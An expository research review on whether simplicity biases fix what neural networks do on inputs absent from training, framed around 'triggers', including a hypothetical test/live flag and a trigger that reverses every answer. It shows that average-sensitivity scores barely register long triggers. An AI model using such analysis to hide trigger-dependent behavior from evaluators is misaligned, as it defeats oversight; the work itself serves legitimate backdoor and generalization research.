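# Do simplicity biases constrain what neural networks do on inputs absent from training?

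## Why training data leave behavior on unseen inputs open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text coded as numbers, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a network's architecture and training method to produce functions that are simple by some stated measure. Many researchers think this bias helps explain why trained networks do well on new examples of a familiar kind. Whether it also determines what a network does on inputs of a kind absent from training is a separate question, which matters most for triggers, input patterns that could switch a network's behavior. An attacker can plant a trigger in the training data, but this section concerns triggers that never occurred in training.

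### Training and the training support

Supervised training uses examples that each pair an input with the desired output. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. Large networks can usually reduce their errors on the training examples to zero. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that they can do so even when the labels are random. A function that fits all the training data exactly is called an interpolator, and a training set usually has a great many of them.

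Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions that take seven bits and return one, so there are 128 possible inputs. Training on 64 of them leaves 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) that fit the data, one for each way of labeling the other 64. A learner that picks among these at random does no better than chance on the unseen inputs. Neural networks did better when the target function was simple, but they got significantly worse at simple targets when the researchers weakened the networks' bias toward simple functions by starting training from more widely spread random weights. On very complex targets, the networks did poorly from either starting point. The networks' success on unseen inputs therefore depended on their bias as well as the data, and the bias helped only when it suited the target.

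The held-out inputs in that experiment were absent from training but came from the same pool as the training inputs. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) distinguishes this case from two others, in which test inputs come from a different distribution or lie outside the support of the training distribution. The training support is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce, and inputs outside it are off-support. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation as prediction on off-support inputs. With enough samples, a rare input will appear in the training data and contribute to the loss, but an off-support input never will.

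The boundary between inputs that training covers and inputs it doesn't is sometimes blurry. If a network's architecture makes it treat a shifted image exactly like the original, it will behave predictably on shifted images that were absent from training. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) therefore treats the support of the training data as precise only up to such symmetries.

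### A coordinate that never changes

Suppose that every input is a list of n values, each either +1 or −1, and that one of them, x_k, equals +1 in every training example. Such an x_k is a frozen coordinate. Let f be any function that fits the training data, let D be any function of the inputs whatever, and form

g(x) = f(x) + (1 − x_k)D(x).

On every training input, 1 − x_k is zero, so g and f agree and have the same loss. Ordinary held-out testing cannot distinguish them either, because they get the same score on any test set from the training distribution. When x_k = −1, the factor is 2 and g(x) = f(x) + 2D(x). Since D is arbitrary, choosing D(x) = (h(x) − f(x))/2 makes g(x) equal any desired output h(x).

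If x_k = −1 means that the trigger is present, then with D = 0 the function still behaves as f does when the trigger appears, and with D = −f it reverses every answer. Both functions fit the training data equally well, so the data give no information about which one the network computes. With seven coordinates, one of them frozen, there are again 64 open inputs and 2^64 ways to label them. Mingard and colleagues had the same number, but here further sampling will not lower it.

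Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* and extend it to any missing part of a Boolean input space. They take polynomials that equal zero on every seen input, multiply each by an arbitrary function and add the results to f. The new function matches f on the seen inputs but can differ from it elsewhere. They write that without some further incentive, nothing is guaranteed about the unseen part.

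Statisticians face the same problem with continuous inputs. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) notes that two models can produce the same observed distribution even though their functions differ outside its support. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) therefore requires an explicit assumption about extrapolation for any guarantee outside the support.

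The reasoning so far concerns only what the data determine, but a network's function also depends on its architecture, random initialization and training procedure. Xu and colleagues argue against the idea that networks can behave arbitrarily outside the training distribution, because gradient descent restricts which interpolating function a network learns. How tightly it does so is an empirical and mathematical question. In a small demonstration in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, networks trained only on the inputs 0 and 1 all predicted well at those two points but differed from one another in between. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs, which extended their support into the gap, made the networks much more predictable.

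### Four ways for an input to be unseen

An input may carry a value beyond the training range. One such trigger would be a date field that reads 2040 in a system whose training records stop at 2025. Because dates did vary in training, the data at least contain a trend that a network could continue, rightly or wrongly. Input length can also exceed the training range. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) treats length as the standard example of a hole in the data, since training inputs have some maximum length no matter how densely one samples below it.

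A frozen coordinate has the same value in every training example, so the data contain no trend to extrapolate when it changes. For example, a status flag might read "test" throughout training and "live" after release. The change of flag is the trigger, and the argument about D applies to it without modification.

A token or feature can also be entirely new. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model handles as units, and the model stores a vector of parameters for each one in its vocabulary. A code word whose token never occurred in the training text would be a trigger of this sort. It can be seen as a coordinate frozen at "absent", but whether its weights change during training depends on how "absent" is coded. If "absent" is coded as +1, the weights act as a constant term and training changes them. If it is coded as 0, the weights are multiplied by zero, so gradient descent on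 the loss leaves them at their initial values.

Finally, an unseen input may combine familiar parts in a new way. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A trigger might consist of two everyday phrases that are each common in training but never occur in the same message. For Boolean training inputs in which x1 and x2 are never both −1, the free term becomes (1 − x1)(1 − x2)D(x), which is zero on all the training data and arbitrary when both are −1. There is no sharp line between this case and ordinary generalization, because nearly every long text combines familiar words in a new way and language models handle most of these combinations. The trigger differs in that some possible D would change the model's behavior on that one combination.

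### What "simple" can mean

If the training data don't determine how a network behaves on unseen inputs, a preference for simple functions might. Whether it does depends on the measure of simplicity, and researchers use several.

Polynomial degree is easiest to see on a vote. Three voters each choose +1 or −1, and the majority wins. The outcome equals

(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2.

If all three vote +1, this gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and if one of them switches to −1, it gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. O'Donnell (2021) shows in his textbook on Boolean functions that every function of ±1 variables can be written in exactly one way as a sum of this form, where each term is a coefficient times a product of distinct variables. The degree of a product is the number of variables in it, and the degree of a function is the highest degree among its products, here 3. The squared coefficients, or weights, add up to 1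 for any function with outputs ±1. Majority has weight 3/4 on single variables and 1/4 on the triple product. The degree profile lists the total weight at each degree, from the highest degree down. The simpler of two functions is the one with less weight at the first place where their lists differ.

Average sensitivity is the number of single-feature changes that alter the output, averaged over a stated distribution of inputs, usually all possible inputs with equal probability. In a three-person majority vote, no single change alters a unanimous result, but in the other six of the eight possible votes, either member of the winning pair could overturn the result. The average is therefore 12/8, or 1.5. O'Donnell proves that multiplying each weight by its degree and summing always gives the same figure, here 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4. For functions of n bits, Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive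 Functions Hard for Transformers?*, list an average sensitivity of 1 for a function that copies its first bit, a value that grows like √n for majority, and n for parity, whose output flips whenever any single bit changes.

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, object that the measure does not extend naturally to real-valued inputs and does not explain why a few tokens, especially the first and last, dominate the output in models such as GPT-2. They propose noise stability instead, which measures how much the outputs still agree when all the inputs are perturbed at once.

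Researchers usually measure the simplicity of a function on continuous inputs by its frequency content. A function is simple if, when written as a sum of waves, it consists mostly of low-frequency ones. Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, and the network fitted the low-frequency waves first even when the high-frequency ones had larger amplitudes. This tendency is called spectral bias. It concerns the order in which a network learns, and the network may still fit the high-frequency waves later.

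Description length measures how briefly one can specify a function. Its ideal version is uncomputable, so Mingard and colleagues wrote each function's outputs on all 128 inputs as a string of bits and measured how much a Lempel-Ziv compression scheme, which exploits repeated stretches, could shorten the string.

Parameter norm, the last of these measures, is the sum of the squares of the weights a network needs to compute the function. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) studied very wide networks with one hidden layer and one input in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* They showed that, apart from a condition on the slopes at the two far ends, the norm is the total amount by which the function's slope changes. Joining the data points with straight lines gives the smallest norm, but so do some other curves. The researchers fitted two networks to the same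 ten points and got different functions with equal norms, so even an exact preference for the smallest norm need not determine a single function.

These measures can also lead to different functions from the same training data. If voter 1 in the three-voter example votes +1 throughout training, the data show only that the result is +1 unless voters 2 and 3 both vote −1. The interpolator with the lowest degree profile is (1 + x2 + x3 − x2x3)/2. It does not depend on x1, and it gives the wrong winner when voter 1 votes −1 and the other two are split. Minimizing the sum of the squared coefficients gives that expression multiplied by (1 + x1)/2, so the output is 0 whenever voter 1 votes −1. A preference for short descriptions might well lead to "the side with more votes wins", which is correct and has a higher degree than the first interpolator.

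Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, made the same comparison on a function of four variables. The error, defined as half the mean squared difference from the target, was 1/2 for the lowest-degree interpolator and 1/4 for the one with the smallest squared coefficients. They suggested that a bias toward short descriptions could do better than either, because it might exploit the target's symmetries. Experiments are needed to determine how real networks extend the function to unseen inputs.

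### Three strengths of constraint

Claims that a bias "constrains" a network can differ greatly in strength. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions (2026)* proves that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are biased toward low sensitivity when their parameters are chosen at random, and suggests that this bias strongly constrains what trained transformers can generalize to. The same theory implies that transformers should be effectively unable to learn to copy the first bit, but in the paper's experiments they learn it at practical input lengths. A proved bias may therefore constrain networks less in practice than its statement suggests, so it helps to ask what it is supposed to rule out.

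The weakest useful constraint limits the size or shape of the output. Suppose a function changes by at most L per unit of distance. Moving a frozen coordinate from +1 to −1 can then change the output by at most 2L. If the output was +1 and its sign decides the answer, the answer cannot change when L is below 1/2, but the bound permits a reversal for larger L. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* uses a limit on the derivative this way to get approximate guarantees outside the support. A limit on shape, such as a proof that the output follows a straight line far from the data, does not determine which line it follows.

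A stronger constraint selects one continuation. Requiring the lowest degree profile does this for Boolean functions, since Abbe and colleagues (2024) show that exactly one interpolator attains it. For continuous functions, strong smoothness can come close. Holomorphic functions, for example, are so smooth that their values on a small region determine them elsewhere. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives convergence rates for these functions well beyond the training distribution, provided that one knows roughly where the test inputs will lie. But the selected continuation need not be a good one, as the voter example shows.

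The third constraint, and the one relevant to safety, is that the network does not give an unwanted response to a trigger. This does not require a unique continuation, since many different functions may be harmless when the trigger appears. A unique continuation does not guarantee it either, because the function that a bias selects may give the unwanted response. A limit on the output is enough only if it excludes that response.

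Which of these constraints, if any, do the simplicity biases of real networks impose on off-support inputs? Does the answer differ between out-of-range values, frozen coordinates, new tokens and new combinations?

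## Which inputs the measurements of simplicity cover

Researchers measure how simple a network's function is by running the network on a collection of inputs and computing a score from its outputs. When inputs are a few bits long, the collection can include every possible input. For longer bit strings, researchers usually sample uniformly, and for images and text they mostly use inputs from or near a dataset. The choice of inputs determines whether a low score is relevant to a trigger.

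### Networks small enough to test on every input

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the functions that an untrained network computes when its parameters are random. Their network had seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output bit, so there were 2^128 possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion random parameter settings, recorded the network's outputs on all 128 inputs for each setting, and counted how often each function came up. They estimate that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. All the high-probability functions compressed well under the Lempel-Ziv scheme.

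An argument from information theory gives an upper bound on these probabilities,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of the function f, K(f) is its approximate description length, and a and b are constants for the network. The argument doesn't prove that a network is biased. It shows only that a bias, if there is one, will take this form.

Mingard and colleagues showed how strong a simplicity bias must be to help networks generalize. Their networks with widely spread initial weights generalized worse, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The explanation is that the number of functions with description length K grows like 2^K. With ordinary initial weights, the probability of a single function falls at about the same rate as K increases, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any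 level of complexity.

This cancellation matters for triggers. Changing a simple function's output at one of the 128 inputs adds seven bits to its description, because the description must specify which input. If each extra bit halves the probability, the altered function is 128 times less probable than the original. But the change could be made at any of the 128 inputs, so the altered functions together are about as probable as the original. On this rough calculation, the bias makes an exception at any particular input unlikely, but it doesn't make it unlikely that the function has an exception somewhere.

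Mingard and colleagues trained networks on seven-bit inputs from 1,000 random starts and got many different functions. They could predict the broad pattern with Bayes' rule, under which the functions that fit the training data keep the relative probabilities they had under random parameters. The rule doesn't require the missing inputs to be chosen at random, so it would also yield predictions when a coordinate is frozen in the training data. However, the evidence that training roughly follows the rule comes from experiments in which the missing inputs were chosen at random.

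Larger networks have too many possible inputs for this approach. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore took 1,000 random images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and treated a network's labels for those images as its function. The more probable labelings were again simpler, by a score they computed on the same images. Two networks that label the 1,000 images identically count as the same function, even if they respond differently to a picture with a trigger.

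### Uniform samples of longer strings

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. For strings longer than 10 bits, they estimated average sensitivity from 10,000 random strings. When they drew weights from a wide range, the transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, and did so much more often than the LSTMs. With the initial weights practitioners use, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

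They then trained both types on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but it was lower in the transformers once both types fitted the data. Nearly all of the 2^40 possible strings were absent from training, but each was equally likely to be included, so none was off-support.

In another experiment, the correct label depended on the parity of 4 of the 40 bits. After training on 30,000 random strings, transformers generalized well to new random strings, while LSTMs stayed close to chance. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that low sensitivity does not directly explain this success. With only 1,000 training strings, transformers overfitted in every run. Transformers also did not consistently converge to low-sensitivity functions on two datasets of text labeled by sentiment, so the Boolean result may not carry over to ordinary language.

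For continuous inputs, the counterpart of a uniform sample is an even grid. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) reports that an earlier study, *Neural Redshift* (2024), applied Fourier analysis to a network's outputs on evenly spaced inputs and found that the strength of the bias depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. A score computed on an even grid does not depend on any particular dataset, but it does not cover inputs beyond the grid's edges, and it can miss a sufficiently narrow response between grid points.

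### Scores near the data

Rahaman and colleagues measured spectral bias on the same 200 evenly spaced points that they used for training. This is enough to support a claim about the order in which the network learns frequencies, but the measurement doesn't cover the network's function between those points. Adding a wave of any amplitude that crosses zero at all 200 points would leave the measured spectrum unchanged.

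They also trained two networks, identical except for their random initial weights, to classify points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. Both were almost perfect on the curve but differed considerably from each other elsewhere. This is only one pair, but it shows that networks with a spectral bias need not learn the same function away from the data. Giving the flower more petals made rapidly alternating labels easier to learn, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a winding curve.

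Mathematical accounts of spectral bias depend on the input distribution too. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training splits into separate components, each learned at its own speed. The components come from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the similarity function between inputs that governs gradient descent in very wide networks. To show that simpler components are easier to learn, the researchers assumed that inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere.

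An image classifier that looks simpler near the data may be more complex over a wider region. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found that changes which improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce simpler, lower-frequency functions near the examples of each class but higher frequencies overall.

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) extended average sensitivity to images and text. They took inputs from a dataset, added a little random noise to one image patch or one token's vector at a time, and counted how often the predicted class changed. They kept the noise small because a random replacement could lie far from the original. Transformers had lower sensitivity than several other architectures on vision tasks and than LSTMs on language tasks. They were also more robust than convolutional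 networks to corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 images, and training for still lower sensitivity increased this robustness. These robustness results cover inputs that differ from the training images, but only ones that remain recognizably close to them.

Chang and colleagues measured simplicity bias in CLIP models, which match images with text. They took pairs of images from different classes and separated coarse detail (low frequencies) from fine detail (high frequencies). They then gradually shifted one kind of detail from the first image toward the second while tracking the model's output. To get a score, they divided the model's sensitivity to coarse detail by its sensitivity to fine detail and averaged the result over 2,000 pairs. A higher score means a stronger simplicity bias.

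The score can vary greatly between datasets. For the pre-trained ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the reported sensitivities give a ratio of about 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on PatchCamelyon, a set of medical images. Some of the difference may come from the class names, which also change between datasets. Even so, one score cannot describe how simple this network is on all images.

A higher simplicity score also had mixed effects on unfamiliar inputs. Chang and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's score from 1.59 to 2.39 by smoothing its activation functions and fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.3% on a naturally shifted version of the test set, but fell from 41.2% to 26.6% on images that a standard attack had altered slightly to cause errors. A trigger chosen by an adversary may be more like the attack images than the naturally shifted ones.

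### What a k-bit trigger adds to a score

Suppose that a trigger is a particular setting of k bits, and let T(x) be 1 when all k bits match and 0 otherwise. Under uniform inputs, a fraction 2^(−k) of strings contain the trigger, and changing any of the k bits in such a string turns the output to 0. A further fraction k·2^(−k) of strings miss the trigger by exactly one bit, and changing that bit turns the output to 1. No other single change matters, so the average sensitivity of T is

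k·2^(−k) + k·2^(−k) = k·2^(1−k).

This is about 0.02 for k = 10 and 0.00004 for k = 20, compared with n for the parity of n bits and 1 for copying a single bit. By this measure a long trigger is among the simplest functions, so a bias toward low average sensitivity gives little reason to expect a network to lack one.

The same holds when the trigger modifies another function. Suppose a network computes f on ordinary inputs and reverses its answer when the trigger is present. Flipping one input bit changes the network's output exactly when it changes f's, unless the flip switches the trigger on or off. The network's average sensitivity therefore differs from that of f by at most k·2^(1−k).

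Sampling makes the difference even harder to detect. For a 20-bit trigger, only 21 in every 2^20 strings contain it or miss it by one bit. Bhattamishra and colleagues estimated sensitivity from 10,000 random strings. A sample of that size has about an 82% chance of including no such string, in which case the estimate is the same with and without the trigger.

Polynomial degree gives a different result. With ±1 variables, T is a product of k factors, each equal to (1 + x_i)/2 or (1 − x_i)/2. Multiplying them out gives 2^k products of variables, each with a coefficient of ±2^(−k). Each squared coefficient is 2^(−2k), so they sum to 2^(−k). There are as many products of j variables as of k − j variables, so at least half of this sum comes from products of degree k/2 or above. For k = 10, the share is 62%.

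The trigger's total weight is thus very small, but much of it is at high degree. A comparison of degree profiles starts at the highest degree, so it will register the trigger. Adding a ten-bit trigger to a function of degree 3 produces a function of degree 10, although the squared coefficient of the new top term is about one in a million. If training selected the interpolator with the lowest degree profile (the min-degree interpolator), it would strongly disfavor functions with such an addition. Maximum sensitivity, the largest number of single-bit changes that matter at any one input, would also register the trigger, since T reaches k when the trigger is present.

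Existing proofs about transformers and low sensitivity don't exclude long triggers. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* shows that, for sufficiently long inputs, a transformer with random parameters will have some string at which no single-bit change alters the output. This excludes parity, where changing any bit alters the output, and copying the first bit, where changing that bit always does. It doesn't exclude T, because no single-bit change alters T's output at any string that differs from the trigger in two or more bits. Hahn and Rofin prove that tiny changes to the parameters tend to make a highly sensitive transformer much less sensitive on long inputs. This helps explain why parity is hard to learn, but it doesn't exclude a function with a long trigger, which has very low sensitivity.

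### When training never contains the trigger

So far every string, with or without the trigger, has had some probability. If the trigger has probability zero in training, a score that averages a function's outputs over training inputs is exactly the same with and without it. Sensitivity scores are a partial exception, because they also use altered inputs. They have the form

C(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x′)],

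where x comes from the training distribution and x′ is an altered copy of x. Two functions that agree on every x and every x′ that can arise in this way have the same score, however much they differ elsewhere.

Suppose a system's input has 39 bits that vary in training and a one-bit status flag that reads "test" throughout training. One function ignores the flag, and another gives the opposite answer to the first when the flag reads "live". They agree on all the training inputs. If sensitivity is measured by flipping each of the 40 bits in turn, the second function's average sensitivity is higher by exactly 1, because flipping the flag always changes its answer. The two functions score the same if only the bits that varied in training are flipped.

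Suppose instead that two flags are frozen, and the second function reverses its answer only when both differ from their training values. A single change to a training input can't alter both flags, so the two functions have the same average sensitivity over training inputs. Over uniform inputs, the second function's average sensitivity is again higher by 1, since k·2^(1−k) = 1 when the number of frozen flags, k, is 2. The same two functions can therefore be equally simple or clearly different by this measure, depending only on which inputs are averaged.

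The measures for images and text cover a similarly limited range of inputs. A code word that never occurred in training has its own vector, and adding slight noise to the vectors of other tokens will not normally produce it. Likewise, shifting detail between two ordinary photographs will not normally create a specific patch that appears in neither.

Vasudeva and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the altered inputs did include combinations absent from training. Each input was a list of tokens with one of two labels. Certain "sparse" tokens always matched the label, and so did most of a larger group of "frequent" tokens. A model could therefore fit the training data by reading the sparse tokens or by counting the frequent ones. The test inputs combined the sparse tokens of one label with frequent tokens that mostly matched the other.

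In the first dataset there were three sparse tokens, and three of the five frequent tokens matched the label. Replacing a random token never changed the sparse-token rule's answer, but it changed the counting rule's answer about 29% of the time. The trained model, a single attention layer, followed the sparse tokens, and its test accuracy was zero because the test labels followed the frequent ones. In the second dataset there was one sparse token, and 12 of the 17 frequent tokens matched the label. There, the counting rule was less sensitive to replacement than the sparse-token rule, and the model used the counting rule.

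Here a difference in sensitivity did predict behavior on new combinations. The two rules agree on every training input, so the difference in their scores came entirely from altered inputs. In both datasets, replacing one token can turn a training input into a test input, so the measurement included some of the combinations on which the rules disagree. It would not include inputs with a trigger that requires several simultaneous changes.

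### From a score to behavior off-support

We can infer from a low score near the data that a network will not respond to a trigger only if training favors functions that are simple over a domain that includes the trigger. The measure of simplicity must also differ clearly between functions that respond to the trigger and functions that don't. A preference for low average sensitivity under uniform inputs would cover a domain that includes the trigger, but it would hardly distinguish functions with and without a 20-bit trigger.

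A theory based on description length can meet both conditions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, consider an ideal learner that minimizes

L(p) + N × (average excess cost of the labels),

where L(p) is the length of the description of the model p, N is the number of training examples, and the average is over training inputs. An input of probability zero contributes nothing to the second term. The first term does not depend on the input distribution, so if a trigger response makes the description longer, the ideal learner will leave it out, no matter how many examples it has. Marty and colleagues report that networks changed the features they relied on much as this theory predicts when the researchers varied the amount of data. Their task used images of digits with misleading colors and watermarks, and the theory focuses on changes in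 how often familiar environments occur. It is a considerable step from there to the claim that ordinary training will leave out any unneeded trigger response.

The shortest description may also give the wrong answer on inputs outside the support of the training distribution, so the training data have to rule that out. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) make this an explicit condition. They write tasks as programs in RASP-L, a small language whose instructions correspond to operations that a transformer can perform. They conjecture that a transformer will tend to handle inputs longer than those in training if a short program solves the task at every length and the training data are diverse enough that no shorter program matches the task on the training distribution but differs from it elsewhere. In one of their examples, a transformer trained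 on a counting task with sequences of up to 50 tokens was almost perfect at length 100.

For a frozen flag, the diversity condition holds if the correct behavior is to ignore the flag and no program shorter than the correct one fits the data. The condition fails if the flag should matter, for example if "live" should make the system ask for confirmation before it acts, because a program without that rule is shorter and fits the training data equally well. Low sensitivity can cause errors even on inputs that a network is trained to handle. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that a bias toward low sensitivity makes transformers less able to learn Boolean functions when noise corrupts the input features.

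## Proofs about very wide networks far from their training data

A proof can cover every input, however far it lies from the training data, whereas measurements cover only the inputs on which researchers run the network. Most of the proofs discussed here concern networks with infinitely wide layers, for which a single formula gives the trained network's output at any input.

### How a correction at one input changes the output at another

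Suppose that gradient descent takes one small step to reduce a network's squared error on a training example with input x_i and label y_i. The gradient of the output at x_i lists how much that output would rise per unit increase in each parameter. The step moves the parameters along this gradient, in proportion to the error y_i − f(x_i). Because all inputs share the same parameters, the output at any other input x changes too, by approximately

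ηK(x, x_i)(y_i − f(x_i)).

Here η is the step size, and K(x, x_i) is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is the inner product of the gradients at x and x_i, computed by multiplying the two entries for each parameter and adding the results. Correcting the error at x_i also moves the output at x if K(x, x_i) is large, but has no effect there if K(x, x_i) is zero.

In an ordinary network, K changes as the parameters change. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, summarize earlier results showing that in the infinite-width limit, K depends only on the architecture and stays constant throughout training.

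With K constant, training reduces to linear algebra. Let X be the n training inputs, Y their labels, f0 the network at initialization, and K(X,X) the n-by-n table of kernel values between training inputs. When the steps are very small, the errors Y − f(X) shrink at a rate equal to the table times the errors themselves. A pattern of errors that the table multiplies by a large factor, or eigenvalue, disappears quickly, and a pattern with a small eigenvalue disappears slowly, which is how Cao and colleagues account for spectral bias. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the errors eventually reach zero, and their total over the whole of training is K(X,X)^(−1)(Y − f0(X)). Multiplying this total by K(x,X), the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs, gives the change in the output at x. The trained network is therefore

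f(x) = f0(x) + K(x,X)K(X,X)^(−1)(Y − f0(X)).

(In their version, Ziomek and colleagues print f0(x) instead of f0(X) in the last bracket. Their theorems concern the average over random initializations, where both terms have mean zero, so the slip does not affect them.)

Averaging over initializations leaves the mean prediction

m(x) = K(x,X)K(X,X)^(−1)Y.

Among all the functions that the kernel can express and that fit the data, m has the smallest norm, as defined by the kernel. This norm depends on the function's values over the whole input space, so this measure of simplicity covers off-support inputs. In the infinite-width limit, a simplicity bias therefore selects exactly one continuation, at least on average.

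### Where the initial network survives

A single network need not match the average. Suppose two networks start from different functions f0 and g0 and train on the same data. If d0 is the difference f0 − g0, the trained networks differ by

d0(x) − K(x,X)K(X,X)^(−1)d0(X).

This is zero at every training input. At an input with no kernel similarity to the training data, K(x,X) is zero and the whole initial difference d0(x) remains.

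A very wide network with one input, one hidden layer and no constant terms shows how this can happen. Its activation function is ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden unit computes ReLU(wx) for some weight w, so it is active only when x and w have the same sign. No parameter therefore has a nonzero gradient at both a positive and a negative input, so the kernel between two such inputs is zero.

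Suppose this network is now trained on one example, x = 1 with label 1. For positive inputs it learns f(x) = x. For negative inputs, training leaves the output at its initial value, f0(x), which for this network equals |x| times f0(−1). Two networks that start with f0(−1) = 0.8 and f0(−1) = −0.5 therefore output 8 and −5 at x = −10. Averaged over random initializations, the prediction at x = −10 is 0. Both y = x and y = |x| fit the training example, but they give −10 and 10 at this input, so the average prediction is wrong under either rule.

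The same effect may partly explain why the two networks that Rahaman and colleagues trained on the flower-shaped curve agreed on the curve and differed elsewhere. It can occur even near the training data if an input's kernel similarity to that data is low, because most of the initial difference between the networks cancels only where the similarity is high.

### Straight lines away from the origin

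In the one-input example, the trained function is exactly straight on each side of zero. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this for ReLU networks with two layers of weights, trained with squared loss in the NTK limit. For any direction v, the slope of the output along the ray of inputs tv approaches a constant β_v as t increases. This constant depends on the direction and the training data. A t of order 1/ε is enough to bring the slope within ε of β_v.

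The output along the ray is a straight line because the kernel grows in proportion to the input. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying the input by t multiplies every unit's value by t. With two layers of weights, the gradients grow by the same factor, so K(tx, x_i) = tK(x, x_i). Both f0 and the correction from training therefore grow in proportion to t.

Constant terms in the first layer act like weights on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, so the input tv becomes (tv, 1), which equals t times (v, 1/t). The factor t comes out of the kernel as before, and the remaining kernel at (v, 1/t) converges as 1/t goes to zero.

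A weaker result follows from the architecture alone. Any finite ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each, so a ray must eventually enter its last region and stay there. This argument does not show how far away the last region begins, whereas Xu and colleagues stress that their theorem gives a rate.

In their experiments, trained networks' predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range. They fitted linear regressions to these predictions and always got an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect line. The pattern appeared with different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, so it does not seem to require infinite width or a two-layer network.

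The networks therefore failed to extrapolate most curved targets, including quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, which has corners but is linear along every ray from the origin.

As an idealized example, suppose a network fits y = x² perfectly on [−1, 1] and continues outside that interval in a straight line with the slope it had at the edge. At x = 1 that slope is 2, so for larger x the prediction is 1 + 2(x − 1), or 2x − 1. The error is (x − 1)², which grows from 0.01 at x = 1.1 to 81 at x = 10, where the prediction is 19 and the true value is 100.

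Few functions are simpler than a straight line, but a linear continuation can still switch a network's behavior. For example, the system with a date field, whose training records stop at 2025, might take some action when a score is positive. If the score for a certain kind of record is −0.3 in 2025 and has been rising by 0.04 a year, a linear continuation turns positive in 2033 and reaches +0.3 by 2040, so a late enough date triggers the action.

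### When the straight line is correct

If the target itself is linear, the network can get it right everywhere, but only if the training data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues give two conditions for two-layer ReLU networks in the NTK limit:

- With d input coordinates, 2d examples are enough if they include d mutually perpendicular inputs and the negatives of those inputs. The trained network then equals the linear target at every point in space.
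- With randomly drawn examples, the network converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows, provided that the support contains a connected set which meets every ray from the origin. A cube around the origin satisfies this.

The one-input network shows why the training data must include both signs. Training on x = 1 alone left the negative side at its initial values. Adding the example x = −1 with label −1 makes the network equal to y = x everywhere, as the condition for d = 1 predicts. The ReLU network needs both examples because it can bend at zero, whereas a linear model must use the same slope on both sides and would have needed only one.

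A frozen coordinate violates the condition for randomly drawn examples. If x_k = +1 throughout training, a ray from the origin through an input with x_k = −1 never meets the support, because scaling by a positive number cannot change the sign. Xu and colleagues tested training sets with one coordinate held constant, and others in which some coordinates had only one sign. The target was linear in every case, but the extrapolation errors were much larger than when the training data covered all directions. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition for success, so it doesn't determine what the network does in the missing directions.

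### Other activation functions and architectures

The straight lines come from ReLU, and other activation functions produce other shapes. Xu and colleagues also trained networks with cosine, quadratic and tanh activations, the last being an S-shaped function that levels off in both directions. Networks extrapolated well when the activation function resembled the target function. Tanh networks succeeded on a tanh target but not on the others, and only when the training range was wide enough. Quadratic activations worked for a quadratic target in a two-layer network but failed in a four-layer one, where repeated squaring produces polynomials of higher degree. Networks with cosine activations were hard to train on inputs with many coordinates, so the researchers used them only on inputs with one or two.

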